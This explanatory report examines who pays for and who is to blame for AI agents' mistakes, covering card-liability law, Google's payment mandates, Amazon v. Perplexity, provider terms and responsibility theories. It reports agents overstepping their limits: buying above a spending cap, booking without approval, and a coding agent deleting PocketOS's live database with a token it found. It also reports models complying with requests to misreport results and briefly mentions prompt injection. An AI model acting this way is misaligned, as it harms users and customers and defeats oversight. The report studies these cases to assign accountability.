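**The shop** has probably done nothing wrong. It received an order from the user's account with a valid card, sent what the agent ordered, and had no way to know about the $80 limit. If it described the cartridge wrongly, the user has a claim against it. Otherwise the user depends on its returns policy, because US federal law gives no general right to cancel an online purchase. A buyer in the EU or the UK can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but that right doesn't cover flights or hotel rooms for fixed dates.

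**The card issuer** has to refund most of an unauthorised charge, but the extra $50 might not count as one. For credit cards, the federal Truth in Lending Act limits the cardholder's liability to $50 if someone else used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An instruction that the shop never saw doesn't remove apparent authority. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company gave a pilot a fuel card for certain flights, and he charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company liable because fuel sellers had reason to believe that he could use the card.

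The rules for debit cards lead to the same result more directly. Under Regulation E, which implements the federal law on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given. The liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised.

Both rules refer to a "person", and an AI agent isn't one. This probably doesn't help the user, because a court that treats the agent as a tool could conclude that the user made the purchase. The National Law Review lists liability for an agent's unauthorised purchases as an open legal question. For now, banks seem to treat such purchases as authorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, from November 2026, compares the agent to someone the user has given a credit card. Its main source runs a company that sells identity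 checks, so he has an interest in stressing the danger, but his account fits the older rules.

Small changes to the story can change the result:

| What happened | Would US law treat the charge as unauthorised? | Who might refund it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong cartridge for $75 | Almost certainly not | The shop, if it accepts returns |
| It spent $130 despite the limit of $80 | Probably not | The shop, or possibly the agent's provider |
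| The user asked it only to search, and it bought one | Unclear: it had no permission to buy, but the shop saw a valid order | The issuer, the shop or the provider |
| A thief stole the card details and placed the order | Yes | The issuer |
| The shop sent a different cartridge from the one ordered | No, but a credit card customer can dispute it as a billing error | The shop or the issuer |

These answers are inferences from rules written for people and cards. The hardest case to classify is a prompt injection that leads the agent to buy something for a criminal's benefit. The criminal had no authority, but the order came from an agent that the user had authorised to buy things.

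If a card issuer reverses a charge, the shop often bears the loss, so shops have a reason to refuse orders from agents they can't identify. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only card provider that protects customers against an agent's incorrect purchases.

**The agent's provider** is the party that could have prevented the mistake, and the user can argue that it broke its contract, was careless or misled customers about what the agent could do. But proving carelessness over a $130 cartridge would cost far more than the cartridge, and the provider's terms probably limit the claim. In a similar case, the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved (Vogel, 2026, *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*).

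In practice, the user is likely to bear the loss unless the shop accepts a return. Kiplinger relays advice to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance. If that account had held $80 and had no overdraft, the bank would have declined the $130 purchase.

### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Even if the law were clear, the user would need to prove what they had told the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after a user tells it to find one for under $30 but not to buy it. The provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

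The permission the shop relied on may be weeks old. When a user connects an agent to a shop, the shop's system typically issues an access token, a piece of data that works somewhat like a key. The token still works when the user has told the agent only to search today, and the shop never sees that instruction.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, is meant to supply some of the missing evidence. It uses digitally signed records called mandates. A signature shows who approved a record and reveals any later change to it. In the original design there were three kinds:

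- **A cart mandate** lists the exact goods and price. The user signs it when they are present to approve the purchase.
- **An intent mandate** sets conditions in advance for a purchase the agent will make while the user is away. It can restrict the shops or products, require that the goods be refundable, and expire at a set time.
- **A payment mandate** tells the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

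In the toner case, an intent mandate with a limit of $80 would be strong evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. If the shop had received the mandate, it couldn't argue that it didn't know about the limit. A cart mandate for $130 would have the opposite effect, since it would prove that the user had approved that exact purchase by signing for it, though not that they had read the price.

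Who pays still depends on the law, the card networks' rules and the contracts between the companies, not on the protocol. The protocol also can't show that a mandate matched what the user meant. The shopping agent writes the description in the intent mandate and the user confirms it, so the agent's misunderstanding can become part of the signed record. For example, if the mandate allows "a toner cartridge for under $80" but leaves out the printer model, a $75 cartridge that doesn't fit the printer still complies.

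Fortune lists five things that a complete system would need:

1. A verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task.
2. Limits that apply to that task.
3. A connection between the records that different companies hold.
4. A check before each action.
5. Records that reveal tampering.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's delegation. As Fortune points out, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved, so a user could still end up with accurate records from each company that don't connect. According to Forkast, the Congressional Research Service found in July that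 there was no federal guidance specifically on AI agents.

### Is the user's permission enough to enter a website?

A shop may also object to an agent using its site, whatever the agent buys. The leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that its AI products weren't welcome. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

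Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On that view, the agents needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, so the order had little practical effect.

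On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, threw the order out. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under this law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person. The court considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced", so either Perplexity or the user must have accessed Amazon's computers. It concluded that the user had.

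That conclusion depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief that the EFF, a digital rights group, filed jointly with Mozilla and others.

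The court also worried that a broader reading could make ordinary users criminally liable just for using a browser with an AI assistant.

The ruling leaves a lot undecided. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." If an agent runs on its provider's servers and contacts the shop from there, that might count as access by the provider. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, is closer to that design than Comet is. The court also didn't stop Amazon from enforcing its own terms of service, so a shop can still forbid agents by contract.

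Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court again declined to block Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can show that those servers contacted its own, that would undermine the fact on which the ruling rested.

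Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already denied that Muse can see passwords.

The wording of that message matters to users because, if the customer is the one who accesses the site, the customer may also be the one who breaks its terms. Amazon has more reason to pursue Meta and Perplexity than to pursue individual shoppers, but it could suspend a shopper's account. In the Ninth Circuit, a user's permission is probably enough to keep a Comet-style agent from counting as a hacking tool, but it doesn't require a shop to let the agent in.

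Banks face the same question with more at stake. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase and Schwab are refusing or blocking outside agents they haven't approved, after financial institutions found personal agents operating inside customers' accounts. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Their proposal would cover harm an agent does after gaining access, which the Perplexity ruling didn't address.

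### What providers' terms can shift

Providers' terms put most of the risk on users. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for the actions Claude takes in response to their requests. OpenAI's terms require users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Its US terms also cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI, even if the agent booked a $2,000 flight to the wrong city.

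Contracts between businesses and their AI vendors don't bind consumers or regulators, as Frankfurt Kurnit notes in PYMNTS's summary. If a travel company's agent books the wrong flight for a customer, the company can't use its vendor contract to avoid the customer's claim. It can only try to recover the money from the vendor afterwards.

How far a provider can limit its liability to its own customers depends on where they live. US courts often enforce caps on claims for ordinary carelessness, but California law doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful harm. AB 316 probably doesn't affect a cap, because a provider that relies on one isn't arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind consumers if it is unfairly weighted against them. A consumer could therefore challenge a term that made them pay for every action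 an agent took against instructions.

A new Product Liability Directive will strengthen EU consumers' rights against some kinds of harm. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the maker can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes, so it could apply if a defective agent wiped a family's photos. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the money wasted when an agent orders the wrong toner cartridge.

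Businesses can negotiate better terms than consumers, but they don't always try. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, took senior executives through a simulated crisis at an imaginary company that used agents. The company's vendor contracts didn't specify who would be responsible for an agent's errors, and its records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

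## Is it fair to blame the person who approved?

A contract can settle who pays for an agent's mistake, but the party that pays doesn't always deserve the blame. Blame usually requires knowledge and control. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) counts a person as responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives.

A user who clicks "approve" sometimes meets these conditions. Suppose an agent asks, "Delete the live customer database? You can't undo this." A user who has time to read the question and can safely refuse shares the blame if they click yes. If the request shows only a command and a long string of letters and digits, the user can still refuse but may not know what is at stake. The user whose agent asked to send report.csv to the auditor was in the same position. A user can also lack control, for example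 if a manager expects so many approvals an hour that refusing any is risky.

Not knowing the risk is a poor excuse for someone who ignored a clear warning. But most professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved clearly dangerous commands, so a company that relies on user approval has reason to know that it offers little protection. That company shares the blame for the dangerous commands that get through, even if the user was careless.

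### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. The operating manual, written or unwritten, gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do.

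A machine that learns as it works has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly blamed for what they do. Society must either give them up, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

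Unlike the lift, the model in an AI agent doesn't normally keep learning from each job. But neither its developer nor its user can list in advance everything it might do, so the argument still partly applies.

The argument is flawed because people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they can't predict the result. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the risk without knowing which child will step into the road. A company that knows its lifts sometimes strand people can warn customers or add a manual override. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he treats this as a separate question. For AI agents, it is a large part of the question of who is responsible, because developers already know many of the ways agents go wrong.

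Some people therefore deny that there is a gap. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses Roorda's version of this view, which concerns autonomous weapons. Roorda argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use these weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and that commanders who use them anywhere else are to blame for that decision. By the same reasoning, an employer who connects an agent to the company's mailbox has chosen the arrangement and must answer for it.

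Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that Roorda's argument assumes the person choosing understands the system. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether an enemy could tamper with the weapon's software and whether staff could switch it off in time. A procedure that requires these judgements doesn't give anyone the ability to make them. The argument therefore works better for a company that can test an agent before using it than for a consumer who clicks "connect" based on an advertisement.

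### The moral crumple zone

While Matthias worries that nobody can justly be blamed, Elish (2019) worries in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the wrong person will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Yet managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, and other people had designed the control room.

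Elish also examines the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Elish points out that, under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

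Approval requests can have the same effect. If the harness displayed the command and waited for an answer, it worked as designed, and the log contains the name of the person who clicked.

But Elish can't show that blame is misplaced without a standard for who deserves it, and she mainly describes how the press and investigators assign it. Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had misclassified her and Uber had disabled the car's automatic braking, but the safety driver had also been streaming a television show, according to police.

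Elish accepts that blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer got the blame. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and the publicity came only after months of investigation. Elish expects crumple zones mainly when a highly publicised accident has to be explained quickly and the operator could see that something was wrong but was in a poor position to fix it.

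### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer the kind of standard that Elish's argument needs. They argue that "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, requires more than a human presence. Someone whose job is to press a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but not in control. They set two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing.

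**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, and would behave differently if these changed. They illustrate a failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent that has never deleted a live database may never have met an obstacle that deletion seemed to solve.

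**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but expect the commander to answer for its use, and a commander who accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither meets the condition. An approver who accepts responsibility for commands they can't read is in the commander's position.

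The main weakness of this account is that it leaves important questions open. As its authors acknowledge, it doesn't settle whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. An employee may want an agent to finish a job quickly while the employer wants it to keep every record, so people who accept both conditions could still disagree about whether the agent meets them. Tracing also requires only one suitable person, so it can show that someone is answerable without showing how to divide the blame among several people.

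### Delegation as an excuse

All three accounts give reasons to blame the approver less, but people can also use delegation to avoid responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible for choosing to drink. Likewise, someone who turns on automatic approval to avoid being bothered can't excuse themselves by pointing out that they never saw the command.

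*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating makes it easier to cheat. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

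| Who reported | What the person had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Report each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specify what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of examples, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

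A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of those offered a machine used it, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. Some people may not have thought of the dial as a way to request lies, but changing its labels made little difference to the results. The sums were tiny, so the percentages may not apply where people have more to gain or lose.

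In a third study, the researchers tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how people usually direct AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions that 390 people wrote asked for some cheating, by the writers' own classification. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people to. Typing an instruction therefore seems to leave people less room to avoid responsibility for cheating than turning a dial does, at least when the task is as simple as reporting a number.

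The bigger difference was in how people and AI models responded to the instructions. Among 975 people who acted as agents, many refused requests to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. Without added warnings, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Of the six warnings tested, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.

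If a manager says to "make the quarter look good", an employee may object, but an agent may just produce false figures. The manager never asked for a lie, but if they could foresee that the instruction would lead to one, its vagueness doesn't make them less to blame.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

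The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and Railway's programming interface carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased live data along with the volume's backups. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

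Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's about the token and the deletion but differs on two points. When Crane posted, the data was still missing, and he feared he had lost three months of it. Railway later recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. The narrower tokens he describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of action, so even a narrower token for managing the live site's domains might have been able to delete its data.

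The "confession" in Crane's title is a message the agent wrote when he asked for an explanation. In it, the agent admits to guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, so the message is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The message also quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, but the rule doesn't mention databases.

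| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | The token was in a file the agent could read, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and a backup somewhere else |
| Cursor, the agent's maker | Agents don't always follow written rules | Made the harness block deletions until a person approved them |
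| Anthropic, the model's developer | Its models sometimes overstep, though it couldn't have known about this token | Trained the model to stop and ask |
| Railway, the cloud provider | Its programming interface deleted volumes at once, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo | Added the same delay to the programming interface |

Railway had the most specific knowledge and an easy remedy, which it introduced within days. Its interface had long served scripts that people wrote for a known purpose, but Railway knew that agents were using its platform and was promoting a way for them to connect that same week.

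Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop destructive commands, and a customer who relies on such a promise has a better excuse for not taking precautions. But Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. If he had turned approval off, more of the blame is his. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic. Anthropic knew about the general danger, since it had reported real cases of agents overstepping in March.

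Crane could do nothing during the nine seconds, but he was responsible to his customers for keeping a separate backup. By his own account, he didn't know what the token could do. Railway knew, but left it to the token's holder to use it safely. This is the same split as between the programmers and the commander, so the case probably fails the tracing condition. But any of several people could have closed this gap beforehand, so it is not the unavoidable kind that Matthias describes.

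### What a fair division asks of each party

A fair division gives each party blame in proportion to what it knew or should have known and how easily it could have prevented the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a pilot has a duty to check before a flight that the aircraft will let them do their job, and that its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

Users should find out what an agent can reach before it starts, give instructions they would be willing to defend, and refuse requests they don't understand. Expecting them to refuse is fair only if the agent's maker writes requests that an ordinary user can understand and lets the user ask for more detail. The maker should also enforce important limits in the harness. The model's developer should publish the known ways its models overstep, so that makers and users can plan for them. Services that agents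 connect to should grant narrow permissions by default and make deletions reversible.

An employer has to give approvers enough time to read and the authority to say no. Before disciplining someone for a bad approval, it could show the same request to several colleagues under the same workload. If most of them approve it too, the employer should change the request or the workload instead of punishing the approver.
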